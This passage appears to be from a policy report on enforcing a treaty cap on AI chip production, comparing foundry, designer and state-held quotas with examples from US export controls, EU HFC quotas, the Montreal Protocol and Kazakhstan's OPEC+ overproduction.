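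*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times, reports that attestations from the foundry or an approved packager no longer count if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, Russia or another country that Washington lists as a concern. The same applies to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The presumption still stands however few transistors the chip has.

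The only way left to lift it is for the US government to approve the designer. A Malaysian company with no Chinese parent can apply, but a Chinese company generally needs an export license because the 2025 rule excludes companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries from approval.

This is why TSMC can no longer rely on its own technical check for these customers. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report, says TSMC could previously decide whether US controls covered certain Chinese designs by examining their computing power and other features. It can still take the same measurements, but they no longer exempt the chip from the presumption.

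The Korean report attributes the change to a fear of split designs. Chinese investors could set up a front company in Southeast Asia and have it order chips that each stay under the limit. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors. Three chips with 27 billion each would have slightly more in total, and each would pass the test, even with high-bandwidth memory. They would be less efficient than a single chip, because data moves more slowly between packages than within one, but for many AI tasks that may not matter much.

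Within days, TSMC halted affected orders on processes of 16 nanometers and below until the customers obtain US licenses, two people familiar with its instructions told Reuters. Chinese designers may generally still use the older 28- and 40-nanometer processes, as long as their chips need neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging. Another source said some Chinese AI chip designers could still use TSMC's 7-nanometer process until the rule took effect, though Reuters could not verify the arrangements.

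Samsung also told Chinese customers that it was suspending some shipments, according to 박 (2026), *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*, a Korean summary of Financial Times reporting. The Financial Times named Baidu's AI chip unit Kunlun and TikTok's parent ByteDance as Samsung customers. Samsung has not suspended all shipments to them, and nobody outside the companies has confirmed how many chips it is holding back.

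### What a foundry can check

The two US rules suggest that a quota could safely depend on features close to the physical chip, because a foundry can verify less about features further removed from it. The bureau calls for metrics that companies can verify and names two: the manufacturing process, which a foundry knows immediately, and the transistor count, which the foundry and packager can establish together.

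| Feature | Who can check it | Weakness as a test for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | Foundry | Phones, cars and televisions use the same processes |
| Die size and transistors per die | Foundry | A designer can divide one processor into many small dies |
| Transistors in the whole package | Packager | Includes large gaming and server chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | Packager | Some AI chips don't use it |
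| Computing speed | Designer, or a laboratory with a finished chip | The foundry may be unable to confirm it from the design |
| Intended use | Only the buyer knows | The buyer can change its mind after the sale |
| Who really controls the designer | Often nobody outside the group | Front companies can hide it |

Nvidia's gaming card, the RTX 4090, shows why intended use is a poor test. Its processor has about 76 billion transistors, almost as many as the H100, and some buyers use it for AI. A foundry can't tell from the wafer whether a die will end up in a gaming PC or a server rack. The card has no high-bandwidth memory, so a treaty that used such memory as the test would leave it out, along with AI chips such as Groq's. A treaty based on transistor count would include all the gaming cards. Either test would be workable, because the foundry and packager could apply it without guessing the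 buyer's intentions.

Ownership is even harder to establish. In new guidance, TSMC tells staff to check a customer's locations, parent companies and major shareholders, as well as its packagers and shipping routes. The guidance covers orders placed through intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe and elsewhere. These checks would find a subsidiary listed in company records but might miss a company that has merely agreed to pass its chips on. Even in Sophgo's case, the link heise describes was to the head of Bitmain, not to Huawei.

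A foundry quota depends much less on knowing who the customer is than an export ban does. If TSMC had held a quota when Sophgo placed its order, the 2 million dies would have counted against it whether the customer was Sophgo, Huawei or Nvidia. Huawei would still have obtained the chips through deception, but the deception wouldn't have raised world output above the cap. The Huawei case is therefore weaker evidence against foundry quotas than it first appears. It matters a great deal for quotas held by designers, because a designer could use a false name to get a bigger share.

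The difficulty of measuring computing speed does carry over, and the bureau warns that speed can be hard to judge even from the design file. The treaty could let foundries use transistor counts to decide which chips the quota covers, and rely on laboratory tests of finished samples to decide how much of the quota each chip uses.

The list of approved designers would be of little use in applying a quota. Under the export rules, it identifies companies that the US government trusts to describe their chips honestly. Nvidia is on the list, and its approval could make its figures for computing speed more credible, but a foundry would still have to count Nvidia's chips toward the quota.

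That leaves the attestations from foundries and packagers, and a quota would change the foundry's incentives. Under the export rules, the customer is usually the one with a reason to lie. TSMC loses a sale if it turns the customer away, but it risks penalties and the loss of American technology if it doesn't. Under a foundry quota, TSMC would gain directly from classifying an AI chip as something else, because it could then make another one. It would also be attesting to its own compliance. An outside packager's attestation would be more reliable, but TSMC packages most leading AI chips itself and is one of the 24 approved packagers. The same goes for Samsung and Intel. A treaty would therefore need inspectors or another independent party to confirm the foundry's classifications.

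Designers could still get around a quota by splitting a design into smaller chips. If only chips above 30 billion transistors counted, designers could order unlimited numbers at 29 billion. Customers facing a shortage would have good reason to buy them, even if three such chips did the work of only two larger ones. Regulators could lower the limit, or also count smaller chips that customers put in data centers. A lower limit would be easier to enforce, but it would cover more chips that have nothing to do with AI.

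### Phones, televisions and cars

The November rule is an example of this. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, points out that the presumption covers 16- and 14-nanometer processes that are about a decade old and threatens supplies of chips for smartphones, televisions and cars. Before the change, a Chinese designer of phone chips could have an independent packager confirm that its product fell outside the controls. Now the designer generally has to apply for a license. An industry source told the Financial Times that Washington would probably grant licenses for consumer phone chips, but that the delay could disrupt production considerably.

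TSMC is also holding some orders from non-Chinese designers while it checks them against the new rule, according to InternetUA's *TSMC призупинила постачання чипів через нові обмеження США* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Nikkei Asia's reporting. Washington hasn't banned these chips, and TSMC may release many of them after checking them.

A worldwide quota that used the same presumption would affect far more companies, because it would apply to every designer. Since AI chips are only a small share of advanced logic dies, a foundry that presumed every advanced die was for AI would be wrong several times as often as it was right. If customers had to prove before shipment that their chips were not for AI, makers of phones and cars would do most of the paperwork for an AI treaty. If they couldn't prove it in time, their chips would count against the AI chip quota.

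The presumption would be less burdensome if it began at a certain die size rather than at a certain process. Small dies could leave the fab freely unless they were going to an advanced packaging plant, where inspectors would count them as part of the finished chip. Large dies would count against the quota at once, and the foundry would get that part of its quota back when an independent packager showed they had gone into something else, such as network equipment. Most phone chips would need no proof. The remaining gap would be small dies that a customer shipped to an undeclared packaging plant.

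## How would a quota on chip designers work, and who counts as a designer?

The main argument for giving quotas to designers is that, unlike foundries, they can account for their chips directly in total processing performance (TPP). Google, for example, knows how fast a TPU is because it specified the chip. It also usually knows which company will get the chip first.

As with foundries, the steps below are an inference, in this case from the way designers buy chips today.

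### From registered design to audit

Suppose Google has a quota of 126 billion TPP for the year, or about 8 million H100-equivalents. It first registers every chip it plans to make, listing the chip's TPP, its memory speed, the number of dies in the package, and the companies that will fabricate and package it. An independent laboratory tests early samples to confirm the speed. In this example, Google registers Ironwood at 36,000 TPP and a smaller, hypothetical chip at 18,000.

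Google then orders 3 million Ironwoods and 1 million of the small chips. The quota it uses is the sum over all its designs:

quota used = units of chip A × TPP of A + units of chip B × TPP of B + …

That comes to 108 billion plus 18 billion, which is exactly the quota. Before TSMC starts the wafers, it checks with the treaty's registry that Google has enough quota left, and the registry reserves the amount needed. Without a shared registry, Google could place a full year's orders with TSMC and another full year's with Samsung, and neither foundry would know about the other's orders.

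The number of chips an order produces depends on yield. If TSMC's yield improves and Google ends up with 3.1 million Ironwoods, those chips use 111.6 billion TPP of its quota, and Google has to cut its order for small chips by 200,000. The registry should therefore reserve quota when a designer places an order and correct the amount when the finished chips arrive. It would also have to count good dies that Google leaves unpackaged, or Google could stockpile them, as a foundry could.

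At the end of the year, auditors check another balance:

opening stock + chips received = chips sold + chips installed + chips scrapped + closing stock

If Google began with 100,000 chips and received 3.9 million, it has to account for 4 million. It might report 1 million sold, 2.8 million installed in its own data centers, 20,000 scrapped and 180,000 in storage. The auditors compare the chips received with the packager's deliveries, and the chips sold with the buyers' purchases.

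The designer could also use its knowledge of the chip to cheat, because it decides how much of the chip to switch on. Nvidia's H20, which it made for the Chinese market, is a version of the H100 with most of its computing units disabled. Its TPP is 2,368, less than a sixth of the H100's, so Nvidia could make more than six H20s for the same amount of quota. That would be legitimate if the units were permanently disabled, although the H20 has faster memory than the H100 and runs finished AI models well. If a customer could later re-enable the units, the quota would have counted only a fraction of the chip's real speed. Laboratories would need to measure the chip's speed with every unit enabled, and ask how the designer had disabled some of them.

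### Whose chip is a TPU?

The audit works only if everyone agrees which company counts as each chip's designer. That is easy for an Nvidia GPU, since Nvidia owns the design, orders the wafers and sells the product. But many newer AI chips are developed by at least two companies. Google decides how a TPU should work, while Broadcom turns the plan into a physical layout, adds its own circuits for moving data between chips and arranges production. Google has reportedly also used MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, for some TPUs. Amazon works with Marvell and Alchip, while Meta and OpenAI work with Broadcom. Microsoft has reportedly used Marvell for its Maia chips.

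Two companies can also have rights to the same design. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that his company had access to OpenAI's work on custom chips.

Under a quota, each chip must count against exactly one company. A treaty could choose the owner of the design, the firm that places the foundry order, or the final user. US foundry rules don't have to single out one company, because it does no harm if both Broadcom and Google's parent, Alphabet, can vouch for a TPU.

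| Chip | Owner of the design | Firm placing the foundry order | Final user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPU in a cloud data center | Nvidia | Nvidia | The cloud company or its customers |
| TPU in Google's data center | Google | Usually Broadcom | Google or its cloud customers |
| TPU in a rack delivered to Anthropic | Google | Usually Broadcom | Anthropic |
| Amazon's Trainium | Amazon | Amazon or a partner | Amazon or its cloud customers |
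| OpenAI's first chip | OpenAI, perhaps with Microsoft | Broadcom | OpenAI |

The foundry order is the easiest of these to check, because TSMC has the customer's name on the contract. But giving the quota to whoever places the order would leave Broadcom with one large quota to divide among Google, Meta and OpenAI. If Google moved a TPU to MediaTek, Broadcom would keep the quota. Any trading company can also place an order, so the name on the contract may not reveal much about who is in charge.

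If the quota belonged to the owner of the design, Google could keep it when changing partners. The company that decides how many TPUs to make would also be accountable for them. But ownership depends on private contracts, which companies can rewrite. Google could license the TPU design to Anthropic, and Anthropic could register the result as its own chip and apply for a second quota. Most chips also contain circuits licensed from other companies, so inspectors would find designs with several owners in one package.

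Counting chips against the final user would make the cap more like an ownership limit. When TSMC starts a wafer, the chips' final users may still be unknown. A cloud company might rent one chip to a dozen customers in a week and move it to another country the next year. TSMC therefore couldn't check such a quota before production.

A workable definition would probably treat the designer as the company whose permission the foundry needs to make the chip. Broadcom can't make TPUs for anyone else unless Google agrees, so a TPU would count against Google's quota. The foundry would ask for one signature from a "designer of record" before it started any wafers. If nobody signed, the chips would count against the quota of whoever placed the order. This would give Broadcom a strong reason to get Google's signature, and inspectors wouldn't have to read the contracts behind every chip. If two companies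 each had the right to order a chip, as Microsoft and OpenAI might, each production run would count against the company that ordered it.

### Chips that nobody sells

When Nvidia sells a GPU, the buyer also has a record of the sale. Auditors can divide Nvidia's revenue by its average price to see whether the number of chips it reports is plausible. In-house accelerators have no outside buyer and generate no sales revenue. Google moves a TPU from its supplier's warehouse to its own data center and includes the cost in its total spending on servers. If Google said it had installed 2.8 million TPUs when the true number was 3 million, auditors would have no customer records to check that figure against.

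There is usually an invoice one step earlier, because Broadcom charges Google for the finished chips. That record would be useful even if Broadcom had no quota of its own. If Google took over Broadcom's work and dealt directly with TSMC, the invoice would disappear and only the foundry's and packager's records would remain. Samsung could in principle design an AI chip, fabricate it, add its own high-bandwidth memory and install it in its own data center without receiving an invoice for any of the main parts.

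Auditors should therefore count in-house chips when the packager delivers them. The packager would send every serial number to the registry, and auditors would later pick chips at random in Google's data centers and look them up. By Baker's formula, if 200,000 of 3 million installed TPUs were missing from the registry, a random sample of 34 would have a 90% chance of including at least one of them. The auditors would need to sample from all of Google's data centers, including any it rents, and they would miss unregistered chips at a hidden site.

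They should also start from the registry, choosing serial numbers and asking Google to show them the matching chips. This would reveal whether TPUs that Google claimed to have installed had gone elsewhere.

### The H200 rule

The nearest working example of a designer quota is an American rule on exports to China. Until January 2026, the US government's default was to refuse licenses to export to China Nvidia's H200, a chip with the same computing speed as the H100 and more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that default with case-by-case review for chips already on sale in the United States with total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

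The rule limits volume. The exporter must show that the total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau is no more than 50% of the total TPP of the same product shipped to American customers for use in the United States, counted from its launch until the license application. If Nvidia had shipped 2 million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 1 million to China.

Because the limit is a ratio, it doesn't cap production. Nvidia can export one H200 for every two it ships in the United States. The allowance stops growing once American buyers move to newer chips, regardless of demand in China. A treaty would have to replace the ratio with a fixed total, but it could keep the method of adding up total processing performance (TPP) by product.

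Exporters must also certify that their exports won't delay any American order for their advanced chips, and that making the chips for China won't divert foundry capacity, anywhere in the world, from similar or more advanced chips for American users. Nvidia can check the first claim against its order book. The second depends on how TSMC would otherwise have used its production lines. Nvidia doesn't know what AMD or Broadcom would have ordered, and even TSMC could only guess. A treaty should therefore ask designers to certify only facts they can look up.

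The testing requirement is the most useful part of the rule as a model for a quota. Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent American laboratory must confirm the chips' TPP, memory and connection speeds. The laboratory chooses a sample from the batch and may not have a financial stake in any party to the deal. The exporter must also explain any change in the product's specifications since launch, which makes it harder to sell a faster chip under an old name. But the laboratory leaves the 50% calculation to the exporter. The bureau promises to routinely confirm the claims relevant to that calculation by "any methods it deems appropriate", but doesn't describe an audit.

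Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, reported in July that only a very small quantity of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the bureau. In August, James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that the United States allowed each buyer up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Washington had approved ten buyers, so their allowances could have totaled 1 million H200s. To ship that many and stay within the ratio, Nvidia would have needed to ship 2 million in the United States.

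By November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. Several big Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Later that month, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter to October 25 and was no longer shipping them. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that she gave no reason. Beijing's import policy appears to have limited the trade, so the 50% rule has probably never been properly tested.

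The two November figures also show why a treaty must say which event counts, since an auditor who counted revenue could reach a very different total from one who counted chips stored in Hong Kong. AsiaOne's report implies that an eight-chip H200 server cost about 2 million yuan in mainland China a year earlier, or roughly $35,000 per chip including the rest of the server. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 70,000 chips. Even at half that price, it would buy fewer than 140,000, far short of the 600,000 reportedly in storage. Nvidia may have recorded some of the sales in other quarters or may still own some of the chips, or the sources' estimate may be wrong.

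Chinese buyers also turned to a less powerful product that was outside the limit and complied with the export rules. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. If a designer quota left out such cards, Nvidia could sell as many as it liked. A quota that added up the TPP of every chip going into a data center would be harder to avoid this way.

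The government that reviews a designer's claims is not always neutral either. In The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people with knowledge of the matter said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. If they are right, the staff had less time to test hard-to-check claims like the one about foundry capacity.

### What a designer knows about its customers

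The 50% limit depends on chips shipped "for end use in the United States", but Nvidia often sells to a server maker, which sells to a cloud company, which decides where to put the machines. Nvidia knows the server maker well, but how much it knows about the cloud company is disputed.

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked Nvidia's directors in a June 2026 letter how they checked where the company's chips went (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She cited federal cases alleging that defendants diverted about $510 million in servers to China and exported or tried to export $160 million in H100s and H200s. She also wrote that one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia might be involved in unlawful diversion. The press report she cited for this concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centers. These are allegations, and Nvidia's chief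 executive at the time, Jensen Huang, had said publicly that there was no evidence that AI chips had been diverted.

A production quota would count chips the same way whoever ended up with them, as with Sophgo's order. The dispute about Megaspeed matters for any rule that depends on the final user, because even a designer with a large legal department may not be able to identify that user. US export rules also require Nvidia to investigate warning signs, and what it finds could stop a profitable sale. A designer quota would avoid this conflict of interest if designers had to report only the first buyer's name and the number of chips delivered.

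### Free quotas and mailbox companies

If regulators gave every new designer a share of the cap, people would have a reason to set up companies just to claim one. The European Union had this problem with its quotas on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), climate-warming gases used mainly in refrigerators and air conditioners.

The EU has limited HFC supplies since 2015 and at first gave producers and importers quotas for free. Most went to companies that already traded in the gases, in proportion to their past business. The European Commission set aside a reserve, initially 11% of the total, for newcomers and later also for established companies that wanted more. Applicants shared the reserve, so each got less as more applied.

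That made it profitable to apply more than once. If 100 companies shared a reserve equally, each would get 1%. If one of them registered 24 more companies, it would get 25 of 124 shares, or about 20%, and the other 99 would get 0.8% each. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), some owners registered multiple mailbox companies, and the number of bulk importers rose more than twentyfold between 2012 and 2019. Refindustry, a trade publication, reported that a Commission decision listed 1,386 companies.

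The quotas became valuable as supplies tightened. The price of the most climate-damaging HFCs peaked at 6 to 13 times its 2015 level. By the Commission's estimate, the limit raised distributors' selling prices by an average of €8 per tonne of CO2 equivalent between 2015 and 2019. A free quota of 10,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent was therefore worth about €80,000 a year, and the company receiving it might have been little more than a postal address.

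The newcomers also weakened the audit. Companies needed independent verification only if they reported at least 10,000 tonnes, and by 2019 so many had applied that a typical share of the reserve fell below that threshold. In 2021, 78% of quota holders could report their imports without verification, but they accounted for only 12.6% of the reported amount. The reported total stayed within the EU's limit every year. The mailbox companies' main effect was to take quota from genuine traders, although the Commission says they also made smuggling harder to prevent.

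Under the EU's F-gas regulation, importers of less than 100 tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year needed no quota. *Strengthening the F Gas Regulation* (2020), a position paper from the environmental group ECOS, cites authorities as saying that a Chinese financial consortium set up hundreds of shell companies in Europe to import under that threshold.

The EU tightened the rules with a 2019 regulation that clarified who could apply, and companies then had to file a financial identification form when they registered, according to the European Commission. Applications from newcomers fell for 2020 and 2021, but the Commission still found many quota holders with no apparent link to the gas trade, some sharing an address.

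The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/573* (2024) went further by charging for quotas and setting conditions so that only genuine traders could register. Quotas cost €3 per tonne, according to ChemLinked's *EU unveils new F gases regulation*, so a company with 10,000 tonnes now pays €30,000 before it has sold anything. Newcomers also lost the right to let equipment importers use their quotas, according to the European Commission's *Key changes for equipment importers in the new regulation*. A company that doesn't trade in the gas itself now has much less to gain from applying.

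An AI chip designer is harder to fake than a gas importer, because it needs a working design and a set of masks, which cost tens of millions of dollars on an advanced process. But if the cap added $5,000 to the profit on each H100-class chip (an assumed figure), a free quota for 10,000 chips would be worth $50 million. A front company could then license an existing design, change it slightly and still make a profit.

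A treaty could adopt several of the EU's remedies from the start. It could charge for quotas, stop newcomers from passing them on, and require every designer, however small, to have its numbers checked. It should also count companies with the same ultimate owner as one and refuse a separate quota for a lightly modified copy of someone else's chip. Some front companies would probably still get quotas, as the Sophgo case suggests. But as long as foundries checked every order against the registry, those companies could only take quota from other designers, not increase total production.

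Stricter entry rules would also protect the companies that already have quotas. If regulators based the first quotas on chips made in 2025, Nvidia and Google would get large shares and OpenAI, whose first chip began shipping in 2026, would get nothing. OpenAI would need regulators to reserve some quota for newcomers. Regulators could reasonably limit that reserve to companies with a finished chip that a laboratory had measured and a foundry was ready to make, but OpenAI would then have to pay for the design before it knew whether it could produce any chips.

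## What happens when states hold the quotas and divide them among firms?

Under most treaties, a national government would decide how much quota a newcomer such as OpenAI received. Treaties are agreements between states, so Nvidia and TSMC can't sign them, and the bodies that run treaties rarely have courts or police that could punish a company. States therefore promise to control what happens on their territory and pass laws that make companies comply.

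The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues follows this pattern. Each party agrees not to conduct large training runs and "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct them. The draft cites two American laws as precedents. Congress passed an act in 1998 to make US companies obey the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it amended the Clean Air Act after the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting gases. A chip treaty could still name TSMC or Google as a quota holder, but the quota would bind TSMC only if Taiwan passed a similar law, and Google only if the United States did.

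### From a national quota to a factory

Suppose again that the US has a quota of 20 million H100-equivalents for the year. Congress would first have to ban companies from producing AI chips without a permit. The Commerce Department or another agency would then divide the national quota among firms, a step called sub-allocation.

The agency could divide the quota by past output, which requires only production records. But in a fast-growing industry, each firm's share depends heavily on which year the agency picks. Say an established designer made 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and 15 million in 2026, while a newcomer made 1 million and then 5 million. With 2025 as the base year, the newcomer would get 1.8 million of the 20 million. With 2026, it would get 5 million.

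An auction would avoid that choice, and the government would keep the revenue. A newcomer could buy as much as it could afford, but the big cloud companies could afford far more, so the agency would probably have to limit each bidder's share.

Officials could also divide the quotas case by case. This would let them reserve chips for universities or the military, or help a company that had just opened a plant, but it would give every company a reason to lobby them.

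After dividing the quota, the agency would have to enforce it. It could station staff in the chip plants, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. It could fine a company that exceeded its permit, or suspend the permit.

At the end of the year, the United States would report its firms' output to the treaty's administrators, broken down by product and permit holder. If the total came to 21 million, a million over its quota, the United States would have broken the treaty, whichever firm was to blame, and the administrators might deduct the excess from its next quota. If Google made half a million too many and AMD half a million too few, the United States would still be within its limit, and Google's excess would be a domestic matter. This flexibility is useful when yields are hard to predict. Foundry and designer quotas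 offer it only if the treaty lets companies trade.

### Which chips are a country's own?

The treaty has to say whether a chip counts where companies fabricate it, design it or install it, and each method ranks countries differently.

The best evidence on where chips are installed is a little old. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an early 2025 analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, uses SemiAnalysis data to put over 50% of the world's AI data center capacity in the United States. It also projected that Malaysia would overtake every country except the United States and China by 2026, but Washington has since tightened its rules on exports to Malaysia, so the projection may not have come true.

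| What the quota counts | Likely ranking | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chips fabricated in the country | Taiwan far ahead, with China, South Korea and the United States well behind | TSMC has about 90% of advanced fabrication, mostly in Taiwan |
| Chips designed by its companies | United States, then China | Four American designers take 80 to 85% of CoWoS packaging |
| Chips installed in its data centers | United States, then China, then perhaps Malaysia | Data center capacity in early 2025 and projections made then |

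Under a cap of 30 million H100-equivalents, these shares would give the United States a quota of about 25 million if based on chip design, about 15 million if based on installation, and a small fraction of either if based on fabrication. Taiwan would get most of the world's quota under the fabrication method and almost none under the other two. Each government would have a reason to prefer the method that gave it the largest quota, and could probably find a credible technical argument for it.

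A chip's location isn't a good guide to who uses it. CSIS expected the Chinese company ByteDance to lease 628 megawatts of data center capacity in Malaysia by 2027, or about 18% of the country's projected total. If quotas limited the chips installed in each country, ByteDance's computing power would count against Malaysia's quota.

Foreign-owned fabs need their own rule. TSMC has plants in Arizona, and Samsung has plants in Texas. The treaty could count their output against the quota of the country where the plant is or the country where the owner has its headquarters. Counting by location is more practical, because Taiwan's inspectors can't enter a plant in Arizona without American permission. But this rule would encourage companies to build new plants in countries with unused quota.

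### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol shows that states can hold production quotas and pass them on to companies. *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* initially gave each developed country two limits, both based on its own figures for 1986. One covered the amount it produced, and the other the amount it consumed. In the text that UNEP, the UN's environment agency, publishes, the definition is:

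consumption = production + imports − exports

The treaty weights each gas by how much ozone it destroys, much as a chip quota would weight each chip by its TPP. A kilogram of CFC-115, for example, counts as 0.6 kilograms of CFC-11.

For AI chips, the two limits would combine the first and third ways of counting. Suppose Taiwan produces 27 million H100-equivalents and exports 26 million. Its consumption is then 1 million. If the United States produces 2 million, imports 15 million and exports 1 million, it consumes 16 million. Across all members, imports and exports cancel out, so total consumption should equal total production, apart from chips in transit and trade with outsiders. If Taiwan reported exporting 15 million to the United States and the United States reported importing 17 million from Taiwan, inspectors would know that something was wrong.

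The ozone treaty's definition excludes gases already inside a manufactured product, so importing a refrigerator that contained CFCs didn't count as importing CFCs. A chip treaty that copied this exclusion would not count the many AI chips that cross borders inside servers.

The treaty also subtracts any gas that a country destroys with an approved technology from its production, and a chip treaty might copy this rule. It could give a country credit, measured in TPP, for old chips that it destroyed in front of inspectors. Countries could then replace aging chips without anyone having to estimate how long chips last. Negotiators would have to leave the credit out of the consumption figure if they wanted that figure to match the trade records.

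In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency handed out the quota as allowances. For the main CFCs, each company's allowances depended on its business in 1986. A company used a production allowance and a consumption allowance for each kilogram it made, but only a consumption allowance for each kilogram it imported. If it exported the gas, it could get a consumption allowance back. Companies could also sell allowances to each other. Officials didn't need to care which company made the gas, because the agency's total never exceeded what the treaty allowed the United States.

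Countries could shift production too. Article 2(5) of the Montreal Protocol lets a party transfer any part of its production limit to another, as long as their combined output stays within their combined limits. With a similar clause, Taiwan could transfer quota to the United States when TSMC moved a production line to Arizona, without renegotiating the whole treaty.

The ozone treaty succeeded, but under easier conditions than AI chip quotas would face. Chemical companies could sell replacements for CFCs, and several expected to profit from them. AI chips have no comparable substitute, so a government that limited them would be asking its industry to give up sales and, perhaps, its military to fall behind.

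### Kazakhstan's oil

OPEC+, a group of oil producers that includes OPEC members and allies such as Russia, sets a production target for each country and leaves the government to decide which companies should pump less. Kazakhstan has repeatedly exceeded its target and has said it can't control the companies responsible.

In early March 2025, Kazakhstan's energy ministry asked the foreign companies that run the country's two largest oil fields, Tengiz and Kashagan, to cut production. The deputy energy minister said the companies had received the request well, according to Argus Media's *Kazakhstan seeks Tengiz and Kashagan output cuts* (2025). He aimed to lower national output that month by 297,000 barrels a day, to 1.45 million.

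Kazakhstan's oil output rose by 43,000 barrels a day to a record 1.79 million, 22% above its Opec+ target of 1.468 million. Argus Media's *Kazakhstan continues to massively exceed Opec+ target* (2025) reports that Chevron, which leads the Tengiz project, had just spent $50 billion expanding it and told the government that it could not reduce output. The government then sought cuts from smaller fields run by domestic companies. But all the fields other than Tengiz and Kashagan together produced only about 500,000 barrels a day, so they would have had to cut their output by almost two-thirds for the country to meet its target.

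In a Reuters interview that Zawya carried in April, the energy minister, Erlan Akkenzhenov, said the government didn't control production at the three largest projects, which account for 70% of the country's oil, "because our international colleagues make the decisions". The state oil company owns 20% of the Tengiz venture, about 17% of Kashagan and 10% of Karachaganak. But Akkenzhenov also said that Kazakhstan would put its national interests ahead of the group's. It is hard to tell how much of the excess the government was unable, rather than unwilling, to prevent.

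Kazakhstan continued to overproduce. Its output averaged 1.758 million barrels a day in the first quarter of 2025 and 1.85 million in the third (Ahmadova, 2025, *OPEC updates on Kazakhstan's Sep. 2025 oil output*). In September, output was 306,000 barrels a day above the quota after adjustments for earlier excesses (TASS, *Eight OPEC+ countries increase oil output by 571,000 bpd in September*, based on OPEC data). Even in October, when maintenance at Tengiz reduced output to 1.69 million barrels a day, Kazakhstan exceeded its quota by 134,000 (Reuters, 2025, *Kazakhstan's October oil output down 10% from September, source says*).

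Kazakhstan's quota has since risen to 1.628 million barrels a day, according to Haidar's *Kazakhstan OPEC+ Oil Production Target Rises After Output Agreement* (2026). Xinhua's *Kazakhstan's oil, gas condensate output falls 6.8 pct in January-October* (2026) reports that the country's output fell 6.8% in the first ten months of 2026. That figure includes condensate, a light liquid the quota excludes, so it doesn't show whether Kazakhstan now complies.

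Foreign ownership can't be the whole explanation. According to Argus Media, seven of the eight countries that had agreed to extra cuts produced above their targets between January 2024 and March 2025. One of the seven was Saudi Arabia, whose state company controls its oil production, although it exceeded its target only slightly.

Everyone in OPEC+ could see that Kazakhstan was over its quota, but the group's main remedy was to have countries promise to compensate with later cuts, and Kazakhstan kept missing its own schedule. Argus Media reports that frustration with Kazakhstan is thought to have contributed to the others' decision to raise their own output from April 2025. In a chip treaty, the equivalent would be China responding to extra American chips by making more of its own, and the cap might not last many rounds of this.

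A chip treaty could make Kazakhstan's excuse harder to use. It could require each state, before receiving any quota, to have a law that lets it stop production at any plant on its territory, whoever owns it. The United States would then have clear authority over TSMC's fabs in Arizona, though it might not use it.

The more recent dispute in OPEC+ is over how to set the quotas. The group planned to base its 2027 targets on its first review of how much each member could produce. *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026) reports that the review put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day, which Iraq considers too low, and that the group postponed the decision at its November 29 meeting. The article's sources say Kazakhstan also objected to its figure, but Kazakhstan's energy ministry denies this, according to *Kazakhstan and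 Six OPEC+ Countries Reaffirm Commitment to Oil Market Stability* (Kemelova, 2026). Iraq has threatened to leave the group unless it gets a larger quota, and the United Arab Emirates left in May.

Basing chip quotas on capacity would create the same dispute and give every state a reason to build more fabs. Negotiators would do better to base the quotas on data from a past year.

### American caps on other countries

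The United States has also tried setting national limits on AI chips, though on other countries' imports rather than on production. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, exempted 18 allies and kept existing bans on countries such as China. For around 120 other countries, it capped imports of advanced chips.

Each of these countries could import 49,901 H100-equivalents in total through 2027, according to CSIS. A country could use up this allowance, about 790 million TPP, in the first year. A government that made an agreement with Washington on security and energy could roughly double its cap to 100,000, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Biden administration proposes new rules on exporting AI chips* reports.

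Alongside the country caps, the rule created two kinds of authorization for companies. A company based in one of the capped countries could apply to install up to about 100,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and 320,000 by the end of 2027. A company from the United States or an exempt ally could get a broader authorization to build data centers abroad. American companies with this broader authorization had to keep at least half of their AI computing power at home and could place no more than 7% in any one capped country.

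For a large company, 7% could be more than a whole country's cap. An American cloud company with 2 million H100-equivalents could have put 140,000 of them in Malaysia, almost three times Malaysia's basic allocation. The importing country would also have had little say over how its cap was divided among firms, because Washington would have decided which export licenses to approve.

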